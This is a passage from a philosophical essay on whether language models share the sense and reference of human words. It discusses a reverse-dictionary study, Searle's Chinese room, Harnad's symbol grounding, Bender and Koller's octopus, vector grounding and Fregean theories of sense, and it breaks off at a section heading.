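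The researchers also tested whether the model was just copying. They gave it an example that paired the description it would have to complete with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly produced the right word, even though the only example with that description still had the wrong label.

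They took the model's internal state at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as its representation of the concept, so the vector came from the description, before the model had produced the word. They calculated how similar each object's vector was to every other object's and found that the pattern of similarities depended little on the examples in the prompt. The patterns with 24 and 120 examples had a correlation of 0.97.

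Xu and colleagues used these vectors to predict three kinds of human data:

- **Similarity ratings.** People had rated 999 pairs of words for similarity in meaning.
- **Odd one out.** People had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the one least like the others. The researchers predicted this choice by finding the two most similar vectors and picking the remaining object.
- **Categories.** People had sorted objects into categories such as animals and food. The researchers assigned each of 962 objects to whichever of 23 categories had the closest average vector.

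They compared the results with those from two older sets of vectors, FastText and DeConf. FastText has one vector per word, while DeConf has one per dictionary sense.

| Human data | Llama 3 70B | FastText | DeConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (rank correlation) | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
| Odd one out (correct predictions) | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Categories (correct assignments) | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

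Random guessing would pick the odd one out a third of the time, and people disagree enough that even an ideal predictor would reach only about 68%. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. In another test, the researchers subtracted the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale to get a direction for the size of animals, and did the same for 51 other combinations of category and property, such as how dangerous animals are. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

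Xu and colleagues present their results as support for Piantadosi and Hill. The results are good evidence that a model can learn much of the structure of human concepts just by predicting text, but weaker evidence of shared sense. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" both describe the Moon, but someone could understand both and wonder whether they describe the same thing. The descriptions differ in sense, yet the task rewards the model for giving the same answer to both. The people who supplied the odd-one-out data were comparing pictures of objects, and need not have had any particular description in mind. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

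### Relations among words or among concepts?

Westera and Boleda defend distributional semantics as a theory of what expressions mean, but deny that the vector for "cat" represents the concept of a cat, which includes having fur and four legs. The vector summarises occurrences of the word, so strictly it represents the concept of the word "cat", which includes being a common noun and being used by speakers in certain ways. The difference affects inference, since being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word "cat" rules out being the word "animal". A critic could similarly argue that language models learn relations among words, and that these resemble relations among concepts only because people use words in orderly ways. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the patterns that models learn "shadows of meaningful human language use".

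The comparison with gravity is meant to show that a shadow can reveal a lot about what casts it. Søgaard adds that models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to learn to predict it. His example is a line from a Shakespeare sonnet without its last word: "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____". Someone who doesn't remember that the word is "viewest" can still get close by thinking about what people do with mirrors. Søgaard also doubts that researchers can always separate knowledge of form from knowledge of meaning, because a model that distinguishes verbs from nouns may look very much like one that distinguishes processes from things.

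The reverse-dictionary results support this reply, since the vector for the Moon came from a description that did not contain the word "moon". The critic can answer that the description is also made of words. But if conceptual role semantics is correct, to have the concept of a cat is to have states with the right role. Someone who grants that a model has the whole role but denies that it has the concept is therefore rejecting the theory.

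A more promising criticism is that models have only part of a word's role. People call something a cat when they see one, and act on what they hear about cats. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that base meaning on inference need such connections between language and the world. If this is right, relations among words could give a model at most part of a word's sense, and how much is missing depends on what perception contributes.

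### One network, several sets of referents

The word "and" looks like an ideal case for conceptual role semantics. One may infer "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and may infer either part from the combined sentence. Many philosophers think that following these rules is enough to mean conjunction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that an electronic AND-gate has the same structure. Its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the values might stand for high and low voltage, or for bright and dim lights. They conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already express something true or false, and they deny that those sentences do.

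The ambiguity is worse than their example suggests. If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Adding a gate for "not" doesn't settle which reading is right, because it computes "not" under both. A defender of conceptual roles can reply that if the system asserts the sentences marked 1 and acts on them, that is a reason to read 1 as "true". But this reply relies on how the system uses its sentences as well as on the relations among them.

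The mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of the problem in 1928. Suppose we know only that the relations among some objects have a certain structure. Any other collection with the same number of objects would fit that description, because we can always define relations on it that have the same structure. For example, we could define relations among buttons that match the structure of a network of cities and countries. Søgaard replies that the relations in a model are not arbitrary, since the measure of similarity between vectors is fixed, and many of the relations correspond to recognisable ones, such as distance or belonging to a kind. This makes the buttons a poor match, but researchers are the ones recognising these relations, and the critic wants to know what makes their interpretation correct.

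Twin Earth is a harder case, because neither interpretation is contrived. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth connected "water" with the same things but referred to different liquids. If sense determines reference, as Frege held, this network of connections can't be the whole sense of "water". A defender could use "sense" for the network alone and give up Frege's principle, or use the word's history to supply what the network leaves out. Søgaard favours combining internal structure with external history, and suggests that structure matters more for colours and history more for names. On such a view, a model trained on text from Earth could share both the sense and the reference of "water".

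### Frege on sense without reference

Frege allowed that some names have a sense but no reference. We can understand "Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while sound asleep" whether or not Odysseus existed. But if he didn't, Frege thought, the sentence is neither true nor false, and anyone who seriously considers it true or false assumes that the name refers to someone. Whether the name refers matters little to a reader of the *Odyssey*, but such questions matter in science because knowledge requires a truth value as well as a thought.

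If all of a model's names were like "Odysseus", then "Paris is the capital of France" would be neither true nor false when the model produced it. Schüle compares a model's words to words in belief reports, which for Frege refer to their usual senses instead of to objects. But a word has a usual sense only because it has an ordinary use, in which that sense presents an object, or at least purports to. The philosopher Michael Dummett described a sense as a means of determining a reference, and Gareth Evans argued that a sense without a reference is impossible. Frege allowed senses without references, but he treated empty names as exceptions and held that a perfect logical language would have none.

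Piantadosi and Hill point out that people understand expressions such as "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine could exist. For Frege, the predicate "is a perpetual motion machine" still has a reference, because it refers to a concept, in his logical use of the word, and a concept exists even if nothing falls under it. Another of their examples, "the king of San Francisco", is a better case of sense without reference, like "Odysseus". They also say that the right relations among concepts let a person determine what a word refers to, which is close to Frege's claim that sense determines reference. If that holds for models too, a model that shared the sense of "postage stamp" would also share its reference.

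## The view that models share neither, and the symbol grounding debate

Some philosophers and linguists hold that a system built only to process symbols or text has no meanings of its own. On this view, people supply all the meaning when they read its output, so an internal state labelled "Paris" has neither the sense nor the reference of the word. The argument predates large language models and was first made against programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, the leading kind of AI in 1980.

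### Searle's Chinese room

In that year the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a manual written in English. People outside push in strings of Chinese characters. He finds the shapes in the manual, follows its instructions for choosing other characters, and pushes those out. The manual is so good that Chinese speakers take the replies for those of a native speaker, but Searle understands none of it. His argument runs as follows:

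1. A computer running a program does what the man in the room does, which is to manipulate symbols according to their form.
2. Understanding a language requires a grasp of what its symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough for grasping their meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding a language.

Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the manual and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word.

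*Meaning and understanding in large language models* objects to Searle's Chinese room argument on the grounds that neural networks now do things he thought computers could do only with great difficulty, such as recognising faces. But the room already gives perfect answers, so better performance doesn't weaken the argument. The article also objects that even a rule-follower has to identify a symbol as a symbol and register its position, which gives the system some minimal semantic content. That content would be about the characters, though, not what they stand for.

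Searle meant to deny that a computer's symbols have either sense or reference, since he held that a computer has syntax but no semantics. His Chinese room example makes a stronger case against sense than against reference. The man in the room doesn't grasp the sense of the characters he handles. But if he passes out the characters for "Beijing" in reply to a question about China's capital, the people outside will take the reply to be about Beijing. Anyone who thinks that words inherit their reference from earlier use can agree with them.

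### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this worry the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols inside a system could mean something in themselves, not just to the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that he was less pessimistic than Searle. Harnad's target was rule-based AI, and he thought the problem could be solved.

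His example is learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds more strings, looks those up, and finds more again. Somebody who already speaks another language might make progress, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on what they know of languages and of the world. Harnad's harder case is a learner with no language at all, who can only go round in circles. The reasoning is:

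1. The shape of a symbol does not determine what it stands for.
2. A definition connects a symbol only to further symbols.
3. So a system that has only symbols and definitions has nothing that connects any of them to the world.
4. Without such a connection, the symbols mean something only to an outside interpreter.

Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to perception through two kinds of representation. One preserves the shapes that things project onto a sensory surface, and the other picks out the stable features the system uses to sort things into categories. Once a system can recognise horses and stripes in this way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and then recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Words can therefore be grounded through other words, as long as some words are first grounded in perception.

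Harnad's argument is mainly about reference, since the learner cannot get from the characters to the things they refer to. But it also counts against shared sense. A dictionary contains many relations among words, which conceptual role semantics treats as a large part of meaning, and Harnad did not think these relations were enough for meaning by themselves. Newman's problem supports his view, because many different collections of things can fit the same structure of relations.

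### Bender and Koller's octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the other speaker faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

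Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises the definitions behind the story. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially the intent a speaker wants to communicate. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of such intents, meaning is a set of pairs:

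*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*.

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to the intent it communicates. Training text supplies only the expressions. They concluded that nobody could learn the pairs from expressions alone, so a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Since an intent to talk about a bear involves both the bear and some way of thinking of it, their conclusion implies that a model has neither reference nor sense.

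Language models now handle requests like the islander's well, which weakens the suggestion that a system that learns only from form must eventually fail in practice. It doesn't show that the octopus could handle them, because a model's training text contains a lot about bears and sticks, while the octopus has heard only one long conversation.

Rhee's objection concerns the word "form". Training text is form that the world has already shaped. "Paris" occurs near "Louvre" and "Seine", for example, because of how people have lived in the city and described it. A system trained on random marks would learn nothing about the world. The dispute is over whether the world's influence on text is enough for the model to recover the pairs. Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with inferring gravity from the Moon's movements is an argument that it could be.

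The octopus may also illustrate missing sense better than missing reference. It got the word "bear" from people who used it for bears. If speakers pick up a word's reference along with the word, the octopus refers to bears, but it has no way of thinking about them that would let it tell a bear from a stick.

### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend a conclusion as strong as Bender and Koller's but rest it on different grounds. Their argument has two premises:

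1. A word means something on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something caught in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners could easily have interpreted her words as true. Her intention therefore determines which kind of bat she is talking about. Intention also matters for words with only one meaning, because the same string could belong to many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and can be about a car in British English, and the speaker's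 intention determines which she is speaking.

The intentions can be simple. On their account, Sita has two internal concepts that go with the word "bat", and she intends the animal if her concept of the animal explains why she spoke. A child could meet this condition without any concept of meaning.

Their case for the second premise is weaker. They argue that a model cuts text into pieces that need not be meaningful units, that it is trained only to predict those pieces, and that the same architecture would process proteins or brain scans in the same way. They also say that a model encodes "bat" in a single vector, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the vector the model first looks up, but later layers recompute it from the context. The internal states for the two kinds of bat can therefore differ, and the difference can affect what the model writes next. That looks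 rather like Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that the vectors are open to endless interpretations, but that reply repeats Harnad's problem and doesn't add a separate point about intentions.

They then consider whether deference could replace intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen had suggested that taking part in a linguistic community may be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that this would not settle which kind of bat a speaker means. They argue that even someone who merely repeats a name has acquired a concept from the people she heard it from. If she also gave the name to a pet aardvark, she would need a second concept for the new use.

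Cappelen and Dever had proposed instead that a system's term refers to the dominant causal source of the information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name "Muhammad". On this theory, if a famous boxer dominates the training text, a model telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to any theory that gives each name one fixed referent, but a theory that assigned reference to the internal state in its context could avoid it.

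They answer conceptual role semantics with the AND-gate from the last section. This answer assumes that a model's sentences express nothing true or false, so it depends on the earlier argument about intentions and can't support that argument.

Another argument uses an imaginary language, English*, with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If text in the two languages had the same statistics, training a model on either would produce the same weights, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model's outputs are not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept that the weights would be the same and still hold that the two models refer to different things, as people on Earth and Twin Earth do. People who meant wildly different things also probably would not write text with the same statistics, because what people write depends on what they mean.

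Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the apparent meaning of chatbot output "ersatz". If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot's answer mentions bats, the reader takes "bats" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and useful. The reader is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. On this account, the meaning that the label "Paris" gives an internal state would presumably be ersatz too.

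### The vector grounding problem

Language models compute with vectors shaped by training, not with the arbitrary symbols Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that his problem applies to vectors too. A vector for "dog" is near the vectors for similar words, but this alone doesn't make it about dogs. They call this the vector grounding problem, and begin by separating five things researchers mean by "grounding".

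| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | A state and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and perceptual or bodily ones | "Football" and the sight of a pitch |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Rephrasing a remark until the listener understands it |
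| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A medical program consulting its database |

They single out referential grounding because the other kinds of grounding mostly connect representations to more representations. Linking "football" to a stored image of a pitch, for example, raises the question of what makes the image about pitches. They make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their inferential relations.

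The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. Certain cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because detecting edges helped animals survive, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

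Models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on other people in the same way. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on feedback training, in which developers adjust a model to give answers that human judges prefer. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. Training then strengthens whichever internal states help produce true answers. Those states persist because of the information they carry about the world, so carrying it becomes their function.

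They reply to Grindrod's objection that this stage of training is too marginal to make such a difference. They say the stage need not explain why models are impressive, since quite simple organisms have states with content and a complex system might have none.

A harder problem is that judges reward answers they believe. If they all accept a popular myth, training will favour states that help the model repeat it, and the function of those states might be to track the judges' opinions. A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the paper similarly asks how a tuned model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until they judge that it works. The problem is smaller when the task itself tests the answer, as when a robot must pick up the right object.

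They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed internal directions for whether each square was empty or held the current player's or the opponent's piece. When researchers changed a square in the model's internal state, its predictions changed to fit the new board. Games have strict rules that most text lacks, so the result may not extend far beyond games.

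Under the two conditions, images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They are not necessary because feedback on text can supply the right history. CLIP illustrates why images are not sufficient. It is trained to match pictures with captions, and nothing in that task clearly gives its states the function of tracking the things pictured. SayCan illustrates the same point for bodies. In it, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody retrains the model when the robot fails, so the robot adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. Training that does adjust the model according to the success of its actions can strengthen the connection between its states and what they refer to.

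### What referential grounding leaves open

Suppose a model has one internal state for "Hesperus" and another for "Phosphorus", and both meet the two conditions, so each carries information about Venus and persists because it helps the model give true answers about Venus. Both states then refer to the planet. But the conditions don't determine whether one presents it as an evening object and the other as a morning object, or whether either presents it in a way that any person does. A solution to the vector grounding problem would therefore give a state a reference without determining its sense.

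Predicates raise the same issue, since a state, like the heart probe, could carry information about both hearts and kidneys. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers' traditional worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable when the aim is to explain a system's behaviour, but whether a state shares the sense of "has a heart" depends on exactly which content it has.

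Two models can also have the same internal organisation but different histories. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the states of an accidental duplicate of a trained model would refer to nothing, since no training selected them. No probe or patching experiment could distinguish the duplicate from the original. But the relations among their states are the same, so a conceptual role theorist would have to credit both models with the same senses or neither with any.

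In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. Training might favour a state that tracks something useful for predicting text or earning rewards but that people have no word for. Researchers who labelled that state "fear" would be wrong about both its sense and its reference, although the state would mean something. A model could therefore share neither the sense nor the reference of human words even if all its states were grounded, a possibility that Searle's argument does not cover.

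### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts that models can connect to the world through human language, but thinks that reference takes more than "hooking onto" a thing. One person hears "Paris" and thinks of the Eiffel Tower, while another thinks of a childhood trip. They are still talking about the same city because they can correct each other, answer questions about it, and distinguish it from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. It includes what a speaker would infer, what she would accept as a correction, and which feelings and purposes the subject brings up.

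The proposal also describes how a profile could exist in a model. When the model is in state **h**, it gives each possible next token *v* a score, which in simplified form is

*z*ᵥ = **h** · **e**ᵥ + *b*ᵥ,

where **e**ᵥ is a vector the model has learned for that token and *b*ᵥ is a constant. The model turns the scores into probabilities. For each token, training then changes the score according to the error

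*p*(*v* | **h**) − 1 if *v* is the token that actually came next, and *p*(*v* | **h**) otherwise.

The first quantity is negative and the second is positive. Training moves scores in the opposite direction to the error, so each example raises the score of the right token and lowers the scores of the other tokens. After "Paris is the capital of", training favours "France" over "Texas", but training on a text about a Texan town favours "Texas". After many examples, the weights hold many overlapping profiles, and the context determines which one shapes the state **h**. Rhee describes the result as a derivative form of reference that depends on human practice, not as understanding.

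This adds to Coelho Mollo and Millière's account a description of how the connection to the world might operate inside the computation. It also includes the ways a thing can be identified, which are close to Frege's modes of presentation, as well as the thing itself. For Rhee, a profile determines what counts as the same object and what must be kept apart from it. Lois Lane keeps Superman apart from Clark Kent, so she would have two profiles for one man, just as she has two senses for him.

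Rhee's evidence fits shared reference better than shared sense. One example is research on an older model, BERT, which found individual neurons that contribute to its recall of particular facts. Rhee considers it important that different wordings can lead to the same fact. But we would expect a model to respond alike to different wordings if it shared only the reference of our words. Rhee's proposal also implies that human and machine profiles differ, since Rhee denies that models have the perception, memories and feelings that help to form ours. Whether a model shares the sense of a word would then depend on which parts of the human profile belong to that sense.

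### Harnad's demand as a demand about sense

Coelho Mollo and Millière reject sensorimotor grounding as a solution because it connects one representation to another and not to the world. This objection is fair if Harnad was explaining reference, but weaker if his proposal is partly about sense, because a way of recognising something is also a way of presenting it. A jeweller might recognise gold by its colour and a chemist by its density. Both refer to gold, but someone who had learned both methods could rationally wonder whether the yellow metal and the dense metal were the same.

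On this reading, Harnad's learner lacks the ability to recognise zebras as well as a causal link to them. A model trained on text may have such a link through people, and may connect "zebra" with "horse" and "stripes" as they do, but still be unable to recognise any of the three by sight. Harnad would conclude that it has not grasped any of the three words. Frege's conclusion would depend on whether the ability to recognise stripes is part of the public sense of "stripes" or only an ability that most people who understand the word also have.

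## What would make two senses the same in a person and a model

Whether a model shares the sense of "stripes" depends on what makes two senses the same, and Frege gave conflicting answers. In 1902 he wrote to Bertrand Russell that "2³ + 1" and "3²" differ in sense although both denote 9, because it takes "a special act of recognition" to see that they agree. In 1906 he suggested to Edmund Husserl that two sentences express the same thought if logic alone rules out one being true and the other false. Under that test, "2³ + 1 is odd" and "3² is odd" would express the same thought, since Frege took arithmetic to be part of logic. Schellenberg (2012), in *Sameness of Fregean sense*, quotes both letters and rejects the 1906 test. A short tautology and a very long one are logically equivalent, but a person can recognise the short one as true without knowing whether the long one is.

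Philosophers since Frege have proposed several accounts of sense, and each implies its own standard for when a person and a model share a sense. Frege's pair of arithmetical expressions is a useful test of these accounts, because an account that can't distinguish the two expressions misses the kind of difference he introduced senses to explain.

### Using one person's doubts to judge another's words

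The expressions "3²" and "2³ + 1" differ in sense under the criterion of difference, because a child who understands both can know that 3² is less than 10 without yet having worked out whether 2³ + 1 is.

Schellenberg tries to extend the criterion into a test for sameness. Two sentences share a sense if anyone who understands both and judges one true or false is rationally committed to judging the other the same way. The commitment holds even if the person gets distracted and never draws the conclusion. She adds that understanding one sentence must be connected with understanding the other, so that obvious truths don't all share a sense.

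Speaks doubts that even the original criterion shows that any two sentences differ in sense. Suppose we want to know whether your remarks "Hesperus is visible" and "Phosphorus is visible" differ. We imagine an early astronomer who wonders whether both are true. But the astronomer is thinking about his own sentences, not yours, so some relation *R* has to connect his sentences to yours. Written out, the criterion becomes:

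*s*₁ and *s*₂ differ in sense if and only if there are sentences *s*₁\* and *s*₂\* such that *R*(*s*₁, *s*₁\*), *R*(*s*₂, *s*₂\*), and an ideal subject is unsure whether *s*₁\* and *s*₂\* have the same truth value.

Two uses of the same word isn't enough for *R* to hold between them. Speaks borrows a case from Kripke in which Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and a statesman called Paderewski, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. "Paderewski is Paderewski" can be news to Peter, although it is trivial for Paul, who knows that they are.

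*R* must connect only sentences with the same sense. If it connected sentences that differ in sense, we could learn nothing about your words from the astronomer's doubts. Worse, it might connect one of your sentences to two of his, and if he doubted that those two agreed, your sentence would differ in sense from itself. But to meet this requirement, we have to know which sentences share a sense before we can use the criterion.

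Speaks also considers applying the test only to the sentences that the ideal subject has in mind. An ideal subject could never be unsure whether two sentences with the same sense agree in truth value, and he doubts that anyone has ever met that condition. A philosopher who thinks "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" mean the same can reply that an ideal subject would not wonder whether Hesperus is Phosphorus.

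He does find it plausible to insist that "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" obviously differ in meaning. But that is a judgement about one example, not a general test. It may be enough for comparing two names as one person uses them, but it doesn't help us compare a person with a model, because *R* would have to connect the person's word to the model's state, and whether those share a sense is what we are trying to find out.

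### The view that names have no senses

Millians hold that a name contributes only its bearer to the proposition a sentence expresses. "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" therefore express the same proposition, and Millians have to explain why only the second seems informative. Speaks mentions two explanations. Nathan Salmon appeals to what people use sentences to convey. Someone who says "Hesperus is Phosphorus" usually conveys that the evening object is the morning object, even if the sentence itself doesn't express that. Kit Fine appeals to a relation between the two names in the sentence. Repeating "Hesperus" marks both occurrences as being about one thing, and nothing in "Hesperus is Phosphorus" does that.

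Belief reports are harder for a Millian to explain. A Millian may have to say that Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly, and that the report sounds false only because it suggests she would put it in those words. Frege's pair, "2³ + 1" and "3²", is less of a problem because Millianism is about simple names. These expressions have parts, so a Millian can say that they contribute different numbers and operations to a sentence, even though both refer to 9.

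If Millians are right that a name means only what it refers to, a model's internal state that refers to Paris shares the whole meaning of "Paris". But the astronomer would still have two ways of thinking about Venus, even if neither is part of what a name means, and researchers could ask whether a model has the same two.

### Intensions

Speaks concludes that followers of Frege should say directly what senses are, since a test for telling them apart is not enough. One proposal is that a sense is an intension, a function *I* that gives an expression's referent in each possible situation *w*. Two expressions have the same intension if

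*I*₁(*w*) = *I*₂(*w*) for every *w*.

The intension of "the capital of France" picks out Paris as things are, and Lyon in a situation where the government had moved there. A model would share this intension if it picked out the same city as we do in every situation. Intensions also distinguish "has a heart" from "has a kidney", although the two predicates in fact apply to the same things.

Intensions don't separate "2³ + 1" from "3²", since both denote 9 in every situation. Moschovakis makes the same objection in *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, using the sentences "1 + 0 = 1" and "there exist infinitely many primes". Both are true in all possible worlds, so they have the same intension, but they plainly differ in meaning. Names are a problem too, because if Kripke is right that a name stands for the same object in every situation we describe, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have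 the same intension.

David Chalmers has a version that deals with the names. It uses the ways the actual world might turn out to be, as far as we can tell by reasoning alone. If the bright object in the evening turned out not to be the one in the morning, "Hesperus" would stand for the evening one. Speaks cites it as a theory that does say what senses are. It still gives "2³ + 1" and "3²" the same intension, because we can tell by reasoning alone that they are equal.

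### Procedures for finding the referent

Dummett suggested that a sense might be related to its reference "as a programme to its execution". For example, "2³ + 1" and "3²" both denote 9, but the procedures for finding this differ. For the first, we multiply three twos together and add one, and for the second, we multiply two threes.

Moschovakis turned this into a mathematical theory in which the sense of a sentence is the algorithm that computes its truth value. For "Everyone admires someone, or someone is asleep", the algorithm checks whether each person admires anyone and whether anybody is asleep. It returns "true" if everyone passes the first check or if anybody is asleep. The algorithm can be an ideal one that nobody could carry out, as it would be if there were infinitely many people.

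Under the theory, "A and B" has the same sense as "B and A", but "not not A" has a more complex sense than "A". Moschovakis proves that, for a formal language with finitely many basic symbols, a mechanical procedure can decide whether two expressions have the same sense.

It also allows languages with different vocabularies to share senses. Greek has a single word for the relationship between two men whose wives are sisters. English doesn't, but "Niarchos and Onassis married sisters" faithfully translates the Greek sentence that uses this word, because both sentences are verified by the same check on whom the men married. "Niarchos and Onassis were rivals" is also true and is grammatically closer to the Greek, but verifying it requires a different check. Similarly, a model could share the sense of a word for which it has no single internal state, as long as several states together determined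 the same procedure.

The difficulty is deciding when two procedures are the same. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) points out that computer scientists use several standards. They may treat two programs as equivalent if nobody could tell them apart by their results, or only if they also use the same resources, or only if their code is the same. Under the loosest standard, Frege's two expressions would again have the same sense. *Sense, reference, and computation* (Bentzen, 2020) adopts a strict standard for a formal language, in which two expressions share a sense only if evaluating one is evaluating the other. This fits Frege's remark about recognition, since two expressions differ in sense if people have to calculate to see that they agree.

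However, a standard this strict would be hard to meet if it were applied to what happens inside people. One person may multiply three by three while another remembers that 3² is 9, and it would be odd to conclude that they understand "3²" differently. It is better to compare what each would accept as settling the value of 3². Someone who misremembers it as 6 will accept a correction from a person who multiplies three by three. A model could share the procedure by accepting the same check, even if it retrieved its answer in an entirely different way.

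Names fit the theory less well. "Hesperus" has an obvious procedure, which is to look west after sunset, but "Peano" hardly has one. Moschovakis allows that some names may have only a trivial sense, which their bearer completely determines. Evans thought there was little evidence that Frege himself held a view like Dummett's.

### Mental words and mental files

On another approach, two ways of thinking about the same thing differ in the mental representations that carry the thought. Jerry Fodor held that people think in a mental language. Rescorla (2019), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, explains that on this view, believing that whales are mammals means standing in the right relation to a mental sentence with that meaning. Lois Lane would have two mental words for one man. François Recanati instead describes mental files, each storing what the thinker takes to be information about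 one thing. The clerk with catalogue cards 17 and 32 has something very like two files on Venus, and Peter has two files on Paderewski, both labelled with the same name.

This explains how one thinker can have two ways of thinking of one object. It also separates "2³ + 1" from "3²", because they are different mental expressions. It doesn't explain as easily how two thinkers could share a way of thinking. A brain carries its thoughts in the firing of neurons and a language model in vectors of numbers, so a person and a model can have the same mental word or file only if we can classify these carriers without regard to what they are made of. The natural choice is to classify them by what they do, but that leads back to conceptual role, which Fodor wanted to avoid.

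### Why whole roles never match

Frege's two expressions differ in conceptual role, since anyone told that a box holds 2³ + 1 eggs can infer at once that it holds one more than a cube number. But if every inference a person would draw counts towards a role, learning one new fact about Paris changes the role "Paris" has for that person. No person would then share that role with another person or with a model.

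This is the problem of semantic holism, the view that the meaning of each of a person's thoughts depends on the meanings of all the others. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, report Fodor and Ernie Lepore's 1992 argument that holism would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible. A defender could say that only some inferences count toward meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried". But that requires a principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and Fodor and Lepore agree with Quine that there isn't one.

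Many philosophers have therefore settled for similarity. Your "Paris" and mine have similar roles, they suggest, and similarity is enough. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that it can't do the work of sameness, for several reasons:

- **Truth.** Lying in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead. If "dead" meant only something similar to *dead*, "Nixon is dead" might be true of a Nixon in a coma.
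- **Composition.** People understand new sentences because words bring the same meaning to each. Similarity does not carry over in this way. "Cat" is similar to part of "the leopard is on the mat", since both concern felines, and part of that sentence is similar to part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" is not similar to any part of the sentence about the explosion.
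- **Translation.** A translator has to get from a finite vocabulary to endlessly many sentences. If the words match only roughly, nothing guarantees that the sentences will.
- **Explanation.** Zircons are similar to diamonds, but wanting a diamond does not explain buying a zircon.

The argument about truth assumes that the same thing fixes both sense and reference. Someone who thinks a word's history fixes its reference can say that a model's "dead" is true of exactly the dead, even though its sense only roughly matches ours. The argument about explanation is harder to avoid. Two similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may look very like one without, even though the tiger makes it more dangerous.

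Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, shows where this choice enters the mathematics. One simple measure of how far apart two objects *a* and *b* are is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ(*a*) − *x*ᵢ(*b*)|,

where *x*ᵢ is an object's value for property *i* and the weight *w*ᵢ says how much that property counts. Two people can be close in height and far apart in weight, so how similar they are depends on the weights somebody chose. It is therefore incomplete to say that a model's concept of fear is similar to ours without saying in what respect.

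### Comparing distances in two networks

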